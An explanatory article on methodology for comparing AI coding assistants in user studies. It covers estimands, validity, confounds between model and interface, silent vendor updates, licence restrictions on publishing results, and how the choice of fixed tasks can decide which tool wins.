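# Comparing AI coding assistants in user studies: fixed tasks, fair conditions and valid results

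## What a comparative user study of coding assistants is

A comparative user study of coding assistants is an experiment in which people do the same programming tasks with different AI tools, so that researchers can find out which tool served the participants better. A coding assistant is a product or prototype that helps a person write, change or understand code using a language model, which is a system trained to predict text and program code. The results can help employers choose which tool to buy and help researchers judge whether a new design improves on an existing one.

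Such comparisons are still rare. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 user surveys from 2023 to 2025. These were mainly about ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and most covered short-term effects or single tasks. The reviewers found a notable lack of work on agents, the most autonomous kind of assistant. Use of agents has grown faster than research on them. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reported agent use at 59%, almost double the figure in the company's previous annual survey.

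### Completion, chat and agent

Assistants come in three forms. A completion assistant suggests the next few words or lines while the programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores them. With a chat assistant, the programmer asks a question or describes a change, reads the answer and decides what to copy into the code. An agent takes an instruction, then edits files and runs commands over many steps on its own. If asked to fix a bug, it might read the project, change four files, run the tests, find a failure and try again before reporting back.

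Products no longer always fit one of these forms. *Agentic Education* (2026) describes how GitHub Copilot, which became known for code completion, has added an agent mode, and how the code editor Cursor has grown from a chat-based tool into a full agent environment. In spring 2025, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) still classed Copilot as a tool that did not act autonomously in *Code with Me or for Me?*. Researchers therefore need to name the mode as well as the product, because "participants used Copilot" does not specify which form they used.

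### A session from start to finish

Suppose researchers want to compare tool A, a chat assistant, with tool B, an agent. One participant, a developer with five years' experience, might go through these steps.

1. She signs a consent form that lists what the researchers will record: her screen, her prompts and her code.
2. She answers questions about her experience and takes a short programming quiz, which gives a measure of skill from before either tool could affect it.
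3. The researchers draw at random which tool she uses first and on which task. She gets tool A for task 1 and tool B for task 2.
4. A researcher opens a fresh copy of tool A, with no memory of earlier sessions, and she tries it on a warm-up exercise.
5. She reads task 1, restates it in her own words, and works on it for up to 40 minutes.
6. After a break she does the same with tool B and task 2.
7. In a final survey she rates both tools and states which one she would rather keep.

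The researchers then score her two programs, usually with tests or a checklist that she has not seen.

Real studies follow this outline with variations. Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *The Vibe Paradox*, compared Copilot Chat with Cursor's agent in two 20-minute sessions per person. They cleared each tool's memory, had participants restate the requirements, and collected trust ratings only after both tasks. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, gave each student only one tool and a 50-minute limit. They did not tell students that questions about the code would follow. A person who expects a quiz will probably read the code more carefully. Chen and colleagues ran no supervised sessions. Their participants worked in their own time, recorded their own screens while using Copilot, and sent in the finished code.

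### Conditions, baselines and confounds

Each set-up in a study is a condition, for instance "tool A with its default settings". The baseline is the condition that researchers compare the tool of interest with. For example, *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) tested an interface that shows an agent's work as a graph. Eight people used the full interface, and eight used the baseline, which was the same interface without the graph panel. Because the two conditions differ only in the panel, the comparison isolates the panel's effect.

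The word "baseline" has other uses, which cause confusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that some writers use it for a measurement of the same people before the experiment starts, which cannot replace a comparison condition. Schutz and colleagues use it for the six minutes of brain recordings they made before each task.

In random assignment, chance decides which condition each participant gets. If participants chose for themselves, the most enthusiastic might pick the newest tool, and the effects of their enthusiasm would look like benefits of the tool. Random assignment removes this bias on average, but not in every small sample. Of the 16 people in the *Vibe-GUIDE* evaluation, three had never used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If 16 such people were randomly split into two groups of eight, there would be a one in five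 chance that all three ended up in the same group.

A confound is something other than the tool that differs between conditions and could explain the result. Chen and colleagues had 20 students work with both Copilot and OpenHands, an open-source agent. All of them used Copilot at least weekly and none had ever used a coding agent, so familiarity was a confound. It favored Copilot, but the students still solved more tasks with OpenHands, so familiarity cannot explain that advantage. It may well explain why many of them would rather keep using Copilot.

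### What the study estimates

"Which tool is better?" is too vague a question for an experiment to answer. A precise version names five things besides the two tools' names: an outcome Y, such as minutes to a correct solution; a population of users P; a set of tasks T; the tool versions V; and the way of averaging over people and tasks. Write Y(i, t, A) for the outcome when person i does task t with tool A. The study then estimates

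A comparative user study of coding assistants estimates how much an outcome Y differs, on average, when people use assistant A instead of assistant B. This difference, Δ, is the average of Y(i, t, A) − Y(i, t, B) over people i in P and tasks t in T, with both assistants at versions V.

Statisticians call this target quantity the estimand. The methods article *What Is Your Estimand?* argues that every quantitative study must state one, in terms that do not depend on any statistical model. Researchers cannot observe the difference directly for one person and one task, because someone who has solved the task with tool A already knows the solution when she turns to tool B. They therefore compare averages across different people or different tasks, and rely on random assignment to make the comparison fair.

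An invented example shows how much depends on P, T and V. Suppose these are the true average times in minutes:

| Users and task | Tool A | Tool B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers, small new feature | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| Newcomers, bug in a large codebase | 60 | 55 | +5 |
| Experienced developers, small new feature | 20 | 24 | −4 |
| Experienced developers, bug in a large codebase | 45 | 33 | +12 |

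Researchers who recruit only newcomers and set only the small feature will find tool A 10 minutes faster. Those who recruit only experienced developers and set only the bug will find it 12 minutes slower. With equal shares of each kind of developer and task, Δ is +0.75 minutes, close to a tie. If an update to tool A then saves five minutes on every task, Δ becomes −4.25 minutes and tool A is faster overall. These results don't contradict each other, because they apply to different mixes of developers and tasks or to different versions of tool A.

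The choice of Y, the outcome being measured, can also reverse the verdict, as a study by Balepur and colleagues shows. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements. They preferred the agent even though they did much worse on questions about how their own code worked.

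A study can measure time in more than one way. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants solved 60% of tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. A correct solution took an average of 12.5 minutes of the user's own effort with the agent, compared with 25.1 with Copilot. When the agent's working time is included, its average rises to 27.9 minutes, and it is no longer faster than Copilot. An employer whose staff can do other work while the agent runs would care about user effort, while someone waiting for the fix would care about total time.

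### Benchmarks, trials against no AI, and tool comparisons

Readers often see three kinds of evidence about coding assistants together, but only one shows which tool serves people better.

In an automated benchmark, a model or agent attempts a fixed set of problems, such as the real software bugs in SWE-Bench, and a program scores the output. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but they test the software without a user, who might misread its answer, ask a follow-up question or give up on it. A higher score therefore does not show that users will do better work.

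In a trial of AI against no AI, researchers give an assistant to some people and not to others, and the difference in results estimates the effect of having it. In a tool-against-tool comparison, everyone gets an assistant and researchers vary which one. The studies by Chen, Schutz and Balepur and their colleagues are of this second kind, as is the *Vibe-GUIDE* evaluation, which compared two versions of one interface.

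### The 2023 Copilot experiment

The best-known figure in the field comes from a trial that compared using Copilot with working without AI. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork in May and June 2022. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft or GitHub, which makes Copilot. The researchers randomly assigned 45 people to use Copilot, which was then a completion tool, and 50 to a control group that could use web search and programming forums as usual, but not Copilot.

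Every participant had to write the same simple HTTP server, a program that delivers web pages, in JavaScript. The program had to read a request, return the right file, and give the correct error code if the file did not exist or the request was faulty. Participants could see the 12 tests that their code had to pass but could not alter them. Timing started when a participant received the starter files and ended with the first submission that passed all 12 tests. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

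Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the control group 161, which is the well-known 55.8% reduction in time. The 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) was wide, from 21% to 89%. The completion rate was 7 percentage points higher with Copilot, a gap that chance could easily produce. Both groups guessed that Copilot saved about 35% of the time, although the control group had only watched a one-minute demonstration.

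Peng and colleagues' first measurement was careful, and they noted that they had tested one standardized task and had not examined code quality. Their figure was then repeated without those limits. *Vibe Coding* (2026) calls it the most-repeated productivity figure in the literature it reviews, and adds that every later study of a broader population reported a lower one. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a trial at Google, found a time saving of about 21%. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, found 26% more completed tasks among 4,867 developers at three companies. In contrast, the evaluation group METR measured a 19% slowdown among experienced open-source developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

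A buyer choosing between Copilot and a rival learns little from any of these studies. The control group in the 2022 experiment had no assistant, so the 55.8% compares using Copilot with using no assistant, and the rival might save less time, as much or more. The buyer also can't reliably compare products using separate trials, because the gap between 55.8% and 21% could come from the tools, the tasks, the people, the pay or the year. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in this literature and judged the studies too different to pool statistically.

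The use of a single task is a separate weakness. Erich Grunewald, commenting under Kokotajlo's *Linkpost* (2022), pointed out that an HTTP server is a common, clearly defined exercise with many examples online, and expected the result to be an upper bound on Copilot's benefit. Recruiting ten times as many freelancers would have made the estimate for this task more precise, but would have given no information about other tasks.

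*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a sentence template for limiting such claims to what the evidence supports. Filled in for this experiment, it would read roughly: among freelance programmers who finished one small JavaScript server in mid-2022, access to Copilot cut average completion time by 55.8% (95% interval 21% to 89%) compared with no access, and any wider claim needs more evidence.

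### Four kinds of validity

Validity is how far a study justifies its conclusion. *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (2026) lists the four dimensions that software engineering researchers use most often: internal, external, construct and conclusion validity. A study's strength on one dimension does not make up for weakness on another.

Internal validity is the extent to which a study can show that the tool caused the measured difference. If a vendor updates the model behind tool A halfway through a study without announcing it, early and late participants will have used different tools under the same name. If most of the tool B sessions took place early, the update also biases the comparison between A and B. Researchers guard against this by fixing the version where the vendor allows it.

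External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, tasks and settings. Most of the programmers in the Copilot experiment were 25 to 34 years old and lived in India or Pakistan, and they wrote a new program from a short description. However well the experiment isolated the cause of the time saving, it does not show whether Copilot would also save time for a bank's staff maintaining 20-year-old code.

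Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is meant to measure. A researcher who scores "code quality" only with an automatic style checker misses whether the code is correct or easy for a colleague to read. Balepur and colleagues tested the assumption that people who complete a task understand their code. Students' background knowledge and the tool they used explained 40% of the variation in comprehension. Adding how well they had completed the task raised that only to 42%, so task completion is a poor measure of understanding.

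A study has conclusion validity when its conclusions rest on an adequate statistical analysis of its data (García-Pérez, 2012, *Statistical Conclusion Validity*). One common fault is to test for a difference after every few participants and stop as soon as one appears, which raises the chance of a false positive well above the nominal 5%. Another is to run many tests at once. If a team compares two equally good assistants on 12 outcomes in each of four subgroups, it runs 48 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold it should expect two or three to show a "significant" difference by chance.

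## What is compared: the model, the interface or the whole product

Vendors sell an AI coding assistant as a bundle of a model, hidden instructions, a way of finding relevant code, an interface, default settings and a price plan. When people finish sooner with one assistant than with another, any of these parts could be the cause. Researchers have to decide before the study which parts may differ between conditions, because that choice determines what they can conclude from the result.

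### The parts of an assistant

Suppose a developer asks an assistant to add a date filter to a page of customer orders. Her price plan determines which models she can use and how much she can use them. Unless she has changed the defaults, the product selects one of those models and sets how long it may reason before answering. The model can work only with the text it receives, so retrieval software searches her project for relevant files. The product also inserts the vendor's hidden instructions, known as the system prompt, before her request. These might include an instruction to keep answers short. The model then writes the code, and the interface shows her the result. Depending on the product, this is either an answer in a side panel, which she must copy into the right file, or a finished edit.

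Products differ at each of these steps. *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation* (Eibl, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay, 2025) compares the features of 21 assistants that can write or edit a whole codebase. Some find relevant code automatically, while GPT-Engineer, a command-line tool, adds entire files to its prompt without selecting among them. Some overwrite the old files, while others mark each changed line or open a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before accepting it. Some ask the user questions when a request is unclear, but many do not.

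The effect of each part depends on the others. In this invented example, product A combines a stronger model with an agent interface, and product B combines a weaker model with a chat interface. The table gives average minutes per task for all four combinations of model and interface.

| | Chat interface | Agent interface |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 50 (product B) | 46 |
| Stronger model | 44 | 34 (product A) |

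A trial of the two products would show that A saves 16 minutes. The model's share of that saving depends on the interface, because the stronger model saves 6 minutes in chat and 12 with the agent. Similarly, the agent interface saves 4 minutes with the weaker model and 10 with the stronger one. Changing only the model saves 6 minutes and changing only the interface saves 4, so the other 6 minutes appear only when both change. Statisticians call this an interaction. Because of it, there is no single correct way to divide the 16 minutes between model and interface, and researchers who test only the two products can't detect the interaction.

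### Three comparisons and their questions

Researchers can reasonably compare models, interfaces or whole products.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What differs | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Interface, instructions and settings | The model | Which model helps people more behind this interface? |
| Interfaces | The model and its settings | The interface | Which way of working suits people better with this model? |
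| Whole products | The kinds of people and tasks | Everything in the bundle | Which product serves these people better as sold? |

A company that builds its own assistant and needs a model for it would want a comparison of models. A designer with an idea for a new panel or workflow would want a comparison of interfaces. The *Vibe-GUIDE* evaluation compared interfaces, since its two versions differed only in the graph panel, and the researchers who tested the prototype Aporia also used one model in both conditions. An employer about to buy licences would want a comparison of whole products. This comparison is as valid as the other two, because the employer will get the vendor's defaults and hidden instructions along with the model, and a study that removed them would not test what the employer is buying.

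### Changing only the model

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked in *The RealHumanEval* whether models that score higher on automated benchmarks also help programmers more. They built a web page with a code editor and connected seven models to it. The models are now far out of date, but the design is still instructive.

The study compared eight set-ups, and each participant used one. One set-up had no AI, three offered code completion from CodeLlama 7B, CodeLlama 34B or GPT-3.5, and four offered chat from versions of those three models or from GPT-4o. (CodeLlama is a family of models from Meta, and 7B and 34B are their sizes in billions of parameters.) After a warm-up exercise, participants had 35 minutes to solve as many tasks as they could without web search, and they could skip a task after 10 minutes.

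The researchers wrote or selected 17 tasks of three kinds: short algorithm problems, transformations of data tables, and changes to existing code. They checked that none of the models could solve every task unaided, so that participants could not succeed just by accepting the model's suggestions. The models also had no access to the task description, so participants had to explain what they wanted, as they would at work.

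The analysis covers 243 of the 263 people recruited, and 80% of those 243 were computer science students. The researchers excluded people who completed no task or wrote no code for 15 minutes. This exclusion is a small weakness, because a poor assistant might cause someone to finish nothing.

Participants without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. With completion and chat combined, GPT-3.5 saved 78 seconds and CodeLlama 34B saved 64, while people using CodeLlama 7B took 10 seconds longer than those with no AI. GPT-4o, which was available only as chat, saved 60. Only the GPT-3.5 saving was statistically significant, and no model led people to complete significantly more tasks.

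Benchmark scores predicted these results only loosely. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, the chat version of CodeLlama 34B scored 19% higher than the 7B version, and its users were 22.8% faster (95% interval 2.8% to 38.7%). GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B, but its users were only 8.3% faster (−11.2% to 24.6%). GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly. Mozannar and colleagues suggested that further benchmark gains may bring people little practical benefit after a certain point.

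The data are too imprecise to settle that. The two intervals overlap from 2.8% to 24.6%, so the step to GPT-3.5 may have helped people as much as the step from 7B to 34B. Some levelling off was also inevitable. If time savings had kept growing in proportion to the scores, an 85% higher score would have cut completion times by 102%, which is impossible. The researchers planned for 50 people per condition but ended up with about 30. They also added GPT-4o later, without random assignment, so its results could partly reflect who signed up at that point. It is safer to conclude that buyers cannot work out time savings from benchmark scores.

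Even in this controlled setting, the assistants differed in response time as well as in model. The chat version of CodeLlama 34B took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as CodeLlama 7B or GPT-3.5, and several participants complained about the wait. The delay did not measurably affect their performance, but it may help explain why they rated CodeLlama 34B less helpful than CodeLlama 7B (3.3 against 4.2 out of 10), even though they worked faster with the 34B model.

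The same data allow a rough comparison of interfaces. With models from the same family, people were about equally fast with chat and with completion, but they rated chat as clearly more helpful. The comparison is rough because completion needs a model that continues text and chat needs one trained for conversation, so the researchers could not use the same model for both.

Mozannar and colleagues tested models through one plain web page. They note that the page lacked some functions of products such as Copilot, so their study may understate the benefits of those products.

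### Why API scores may not carry over to products

Researchers usually run benchmarks through an API (application programming interface), which lets software send requests directly to a model. Customers use an app or web page, where the vendor adds the rest of the product. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested whether the API and the chatbot interface give the same results.

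The researchers sent identical prompts to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families, through both the API and the web page customers use, and repeated every prompt five times. They sent the paired requests within seconds of each other, so that an update was unlikely to fall between them. Each prompt started a fresh chat with memory switched off. They disabled web search where they could and told Gemini not to use it.

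Across nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For GPT 5.4 Thinking the gap was 4.6 points, about the same as the 4.5-point difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 when both ran through the API.

The order of the systems changed as well. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API, but on the web page Haiku was slightly ahead, at 89.0% to 88.3%. The rank correlation between the API and web results, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.52. It was only 0.11 on a benchmark where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 where scores ranged from 12% to 63%. Differences between systems therefore tended to carry over to the product only when they were large.

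Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the web page. They added publicly circulated versions of the vendors' hidden instructions. This made the API about as consistent across repeated runs as the web page, but the accuracy gap barely changed. Adjusting the randomness of the answers had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one test.

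None of the nine benchmarks tests programming, so the size of the gap for coding assistants is unknown. The researchers also could not confirm that a vendor ran the same model in both places. Still, the results are a good reason not to rank coding products by their models' API scores. In a study of whole products, participants should use the products themselves.

### Removing a feature to make two tools match

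When one product has a feature that the other lacks, researchers can switch it off. Eibl and colleagues compared GitHub Copilot and GPT-Engineer in a study with eight graduate students and eight professional developers. Each person used one tool for three tasks, such as creating a calculator or extending an existing program. The researchers disabled GPT-Engineer's ability to ask clarifying questions before writing code because Copilot had no equivalent.

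There is a good case for that decision. The study was mainly about how people write prompts and what goes wrong afterwards, and the researchers examined only the first prompt for each task. If GPT-Engineer had asked questions, its users would have supplied more information than Copilot's users in a second round, and any difference in the resulting code could have come from that round. The researchers also state that they do not directly compare how people interacted with the two tools, so they did not need to show GPT-Engineer at its best.

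The study's own findings count against disabling GPT-Engineer's clarifying questions. In 20 of the 48 tasks, participants left out of the written prompt a requirement they had just said aloud, and 13 of the 16 participants did this at least once. A clarifying question might have recovered some of those requirements, and the researchers themselves recommend that assistants ask such questions. Disabling the feature removed GPT-Engineer's help with one of the most common problems they observed, but did not affect Copilot.

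The tools still differed after the change. GPT-Engineer edited files directly, and some users could not tell what it had changed. Some Copilot users could not work out where to put new code from the tool's descriptions. Satisfaction averaged 2.8 out of 5 and did not differ significantly across tools and tasks, but with 24 ratings per tool, a sizeable difference could have gone undetected.

For a study of prompt writing, the choice was reasonable. It would be wrong for a study meant to guide buyers, who would use GPT-Engineer with its questions switched on. Researchers who want to serve both purposes can add a third condition:

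- Copilot as sold
- GPT-Engineer without clarifying questions
- GPT-Engineer with clarifying questions

Comparing the two GPT-Engineer conditions measures the effect of the questions, and comparing full GPT-Engineer with Copilot shows a buyer which product performs better. But with 16 participants split among three conditions, each condition has only five or six people.

### Whole products: the Adevinta pilot

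Adevinta, which runs online marketplaces such as Leboncoin and mobile.de, needed to choose an assistant for more than 2,000 software engineers. *A pragmatic evaluation of software engineering AI tooling*, by Sánchez Hernández and Salvadó Ferrero, describes the pilot the company ran in May and June 2025. For four weeks, 77 engineers in 14 teams used Cursor, Claude Code or GitHub Copilot, with one tool per team. All of them received training first and could ask experts questions throughout.

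The tasks were not fixed. Engineers worked through their teams' existing backlogs and logged 165 tasks. Before starting a task, the engineer estimated how many days it would take without AI. Afterwards the engineer recorded the actual time, rated the tool from 1 to 5, and noted whether AI had done all of the work (100%), part of it (50%) or none (0%). For each tool, the company then calculated

time saved = 1 − (sum of actual times ÷ sum of estimated times).

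If three tasks estimated at 1, 2 and 5 days took 1, 1 and 4 days, the saving would be 1 − 6/8, or 25%. Long tasks affect this figure more than short ones.

| Tool | Tasks | Time saved | Average share done by AI | Rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 44 | about 43% | 74% | 4.2 |
| Cursor | 67 | about 24% | 59% | 3.6 |
| GitHub Copilot | 54 | about 1% | 44% | 2.8 |

Claude Code came first on every measure, and Adevinta decided to deploy it. Sánchez Hernández and Salvadó Ferrero call the results directional and say that the pilot was not an academic study. Whether even the ranking is valid depends on several things besides the tools.

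#### Estimated baselines

Nobody measured how long the tasks would have taken without AI, so the savings are only as accurate as the estimates of that time. Sánchez Hernández and Salvadó Ferrero warn that people often underestimate how long tasks take. With their formula, an estimate that is too low makes the saving look smaller, although they write that it can inflate the measured gain.

An error shared by all the teams would change the percentages but not the order, which could change only if the errors differed between teams. If r is the true time without AI divided by the estimated time, and P is the measured saving, the true saving is 1 − (1 − P)/r. Copilot would match Claude Code only if r were 0.99/0.57, or about 1.74, times as large for the Copilot teams as for the Claude Code teams. For example, if the Copilot teams' tasks really needed 30% more time than estimated and the Claude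 Code teams' tasks needed 25% less, both tools would have saved about 24%. Errors that far apart seem unlikely across dozens of tasks, but a ratio of about 1.3 would be enough for Cursor to match either rival.

The figure for Copilot is also doubtful because every engineer already had access to the tool, and 63% of those surveyed had used it. The company suggested that engineers could estimate how long a task would take by comparing it with similar ones, and some of those earlier tasks may have been done with Copilot. If so, a saving of 1% would mean only that work with Copilot took about as long as usual. Engineers who used Copilot in the pilot said that the 1% did not match their experience and that the tool was very helpful.

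#### Teams and tasks

Adevinta assigned tools to teams to minimise disruption rather than at random, so the teams with Claude Code may have differed from the others in skill, codebase or how they estimated tasks. Their tasks differed too, with only two bug fixes among those done with Claude Code. The 165 logged tasks add up to roughly 265 estimated days, while 77 engineers work about 1,500 days in four weeks, so most work went unlogged. Engineers may have been more willing to log tasks that went well, which would add a further bias.

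The published 95% ranges are too narrow. For Claude Code the range is 42.5% to 44.5%, based on 44 tasks. For an ordinary average, a range that narrow would require savings to vary by only three or four percentage points from task to task. Real tasks vary far more, and Sánchez Hernández and Salvadó Ferrero describe a group of tasks that lowered Cursor's result. Whole teams received each tool, so having only 14 teams also limits what the data can show.

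When the company removed the longest 5% of tasks, the savings hardly changed. All eight of those tasks were Cursor's and made up about two-fifths of its estimated time, so a few unusual projects do not explain Cursor's middle position.

#### Models and money

By default, Claude Code chose a model to suit each request, while Cursor and Copilot used less powerful models unless the user switched. As a result, Claude Code used 60 times as many tokens on the strongest models as the other two tools did. Tokens are the pieces of text that models process and vendors use for billing. Cursor and Copilot cost a flat $40 or so per user per month, while Claude Code's price depended on usage.

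This is a serious confound in a comparison of interfaces, because Claude Code's lead may come largely from stronger models, but it is a legitimate reason for Claude Code to win a comparison of products as sold, where the default model is part of what the customer gets. A buyer would still want to know whether Cursor could match Claude Code with the strongest models switched on. Engineers with moderate experience of Cursor switched models more often, and Sánchez Hernández and Salvadó Ferrero report that their productivity was similar to that of Claude Code users, which suggests that it might.

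#### Unfamiliar editors

Most of Adevinta's engineers worked in IntelliJ (63%) or Xcode (16%). Cursor is a separate editor based on VS Code, so many of its users had to learn a new editor during the pilot. Claude Code runs in the command line, so its users could keep their existing editors. Familiarity may therefore explain part of the gap between Cursor and Claude Code, and that part would probably shrink after a few months. Familiarity cannot explain why Copilot came last, because most engineers already knew it.

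The evidence makes it plausible that Claude Code, with its mid-2025 defaults and pay-as-you-go pricing, helped these teams more than the alternatives did. The size of its lead is much less certain, and the pilot can't show whether the lead came from the model, the interface or the amount spent.

### Defaults, budgets and silent updates

A tool can also change during a study while keeping its name. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse for some users in spring 2026 but did not affect the API.

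On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits had made the program appear frozen. Users could change the setting back, but most kept the new default. On March 26 an update introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. On April 16 the company added a hidden instruction limiting the length of the model's messages, which lowered the score on one internal test by 3%. Someone running a study in those weeks would have tested five different versions of the tool.

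| Dates in 2026 | Default effort | Other problem |
|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Medium | None |
| March 26–April 6 | Medium | Lost reasoning after an idle hour |
| April 7–9 | High | Lost reasoning after an idle hour |
| April 10–15 | High | None |
| April 16–20 | High, or extra high for the new Opus 4.7 model | Strict limits on message length |

A laboratory study with supervised 40-minute sessions would have missed the bug, because no session would have sat idle for an hour. Developers in a four-week pilot like Adevinta's would have run into it regularly.

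Researchers could not have relied on the vendor to warn them in time. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes users trading benchmarks and prompts for weeks to work out what had changed. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and it published its full explanation only after fixing all three. Some of its staff had been using different builds from the public one.

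Other vendors also reserve the right to change their products. Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, which cover Cursor, let it change any part of the service at any time without notice. Researchers should therefore keep as much of the product constant as they can and record whatever they can't control.

| Setting | Before the study | In every session |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Turn off automatic updates, if possible | Record the version number and date |
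| Model | Choose one, or decide to use the default | Record the model and its reasoning level |
| Plan and spending limit | Give everyone with the same tool the same plan and limit | Record use, cost and any cut-off |
| Latency | Schedule both tools at similar times of day | Record how long each answer takes |
| Silent updates | Prepare a few fixed test requests | Run them and compare the answers with earlier ones |

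In a comparison of whole products, the vendor's defaults are usually the right choice, since most customers will probably keep them. A comparison of interfaces needs the same model and reasoning level in both tools, even if that means overriding a default.

Budgets require a similar decision. Researchers can use each tool's normal plan, which shows what customers get for the listed price, or spend the same amount on each tool, which shows what a fixed budget buys. If one tool costs $40 a month and the other typically costs $120, using normal plans may favour the expensive tool, while equal spending may cut that tool's users off partway through a task. Researchers should report which approach they took and how many participants reached a limit.

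Researchers can limit the effect of silent updates on their results by alternating the tools throughout the study. If participants use both tools every week, researchers can compare the tools separately before and after an update. A shift in only one tool's results suggests that tool was the one that changed.

### Licence terms and publication

Some vendors restrict what customers may publish. Anysphere, for example, permits customers to share benchmark results for Cursor only if they include everything others need to replicate the tests. This is good research practice, but unannounced updates make it hard to do in full because the tested version may no longer exist.

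The *Master Services Agreement* (2026) of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, goes further by forbidding customers to publish benchmarks or performance information about the company's services. A user study might not count as a benchmark, but a finding that people worked more slowly with Devin would very likely count as performance information.

It is unclear how much force bans on publishing test results have. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, question whether AI companies' terms of use are meaningful, since people regularly break them. However, their examples include bans on building competing models and on spreading disinformation, which are different kinds of restriction. A university or employer may also avoid the risk however unlikely enforcement is. If researchers drop studies for that reason, or publish only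 results that a vendor is unlikely to dispute, the public evidence will be incomplete in ways readers cannot see.

Terms of service can change during a study. Schneider (2025) reports in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* that Cursor introduced a list of use restrictions on June 19, 2025, around the time of Adevinta's pilot. Researchers should save a copy of the terms when they begin, check them again before publication, and ask for written permission if a clause might apply to their study. Automated testing may need separate permission. Wang and colleagues caution that terms of service may restrict the kind of browser automation they used in their audit.

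### Vendor-run and vendor-funded studies

Vendors have an interest in the results of these comparisons, but none of the studies discussed so far measures how much that interest affects the results. Like the team behind the 2022 Copilot experiment, Mozannar and colleagues included vendor employees, in this case from IBM and Microsoft. They also acknowledge funding from Meta, Amazon and Google, among others. Their results do not obviously favour a sponsor, since the smaller of Meta's two CodeLlama sizes was the only model that left people slower than no AI, but one example cannot show that sponsorship is harmless in general.

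A vendor could influence a comparison without falsifying data by setting its own tool to the strongest model and leaving the rival on its default, choosing tasks that suit its interface, or publishing only the favourable studies. The Adevinta pilot shows how much the model setting alone might matter. Readers of a vendor's study should therefore check which model, plan and spending limit each tool had, whether the researchers committed to their tasks and main outcome in advance, and whether the vendor tested the version that customers can buy.

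## Choosing the fixed tasks

Most of the studies described so far used fixed tasks, which researchers write or choose and give in the same form to every participant assigned to them. The alternative is to let participants bring their own work, as Adevinta did. With fixed tasks, a vendor can bias a comparison by choosing ones that suit its own tool, and researchers with no stake in the result can do the same by accident.

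### What fixed tasks offer and what they cost

With fixed tasks, people using different tools do identical work. Researchers also know in advance what a correct solution must do, so they can write the tests before the first session and score everyone the same way.

Fixed tasks also make completion times easier to compare. In METR's 2025 trial of working with and without AI, developers brought their own tasks, and random assignment happened to put slightly harder ones in the AI condition. Tasks took 34% longer with AI when the researchers compared simple averages, but 19% longer when they adjusted for how long the developers had expected each task to take. This imbalance cannot arise if every fixed task appears equally often in each condition.

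Fixed tasks are less realistic than ordinary development work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* notes that laboratory tasks are typically self-contained, need little background knowledge and rely on automatic scoring. The projects in its trial averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years on average. By contrast, Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness*, gave students an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines.

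When participants don't know the code, an assistant that finds the right file helps them more than it would help a maintainer, who already knows where it is. If the specification is clear, participants don't have to find out what the customer wants, so the study shows little of the benefit of a tool that asks good questions. A short session ends before anyone has to maintain the result, so messy code doesn't count against a tool that writes it quickly.

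### How task choice can decide the winner

Suppose tool A takes 20 minutes on a task that needs new code and 40 minutes on a change to existing code, while tool B takes 30 minutes on either. Which tool appears faster then depends on the task the study uses.

| Mix of tasks | Tool A, average | Tool B, average | Faster tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two new-code, two existing-code | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | Neither |
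| Three new-code, one existing-code | 25 minutes | 30 minutes | A |
| One new-code, three existing-code | 35 minutes | 30 minutes | B |

If p is the share of new-code tasks, tool A's average time is 20p + 40(1 − p), or 40 − 20p minutes. Tool A is therefore faster than tool B, which averages 30 minutes, whenever p is above one half. Recruiting more participants would not change how the result depends on the mix of tasks. Researchers can report the results for each kind of task as well as the overall average. A company where 70% of tasks involve existing code could then work out that tool A would average 34 minutes per task, against 30 for tool B.

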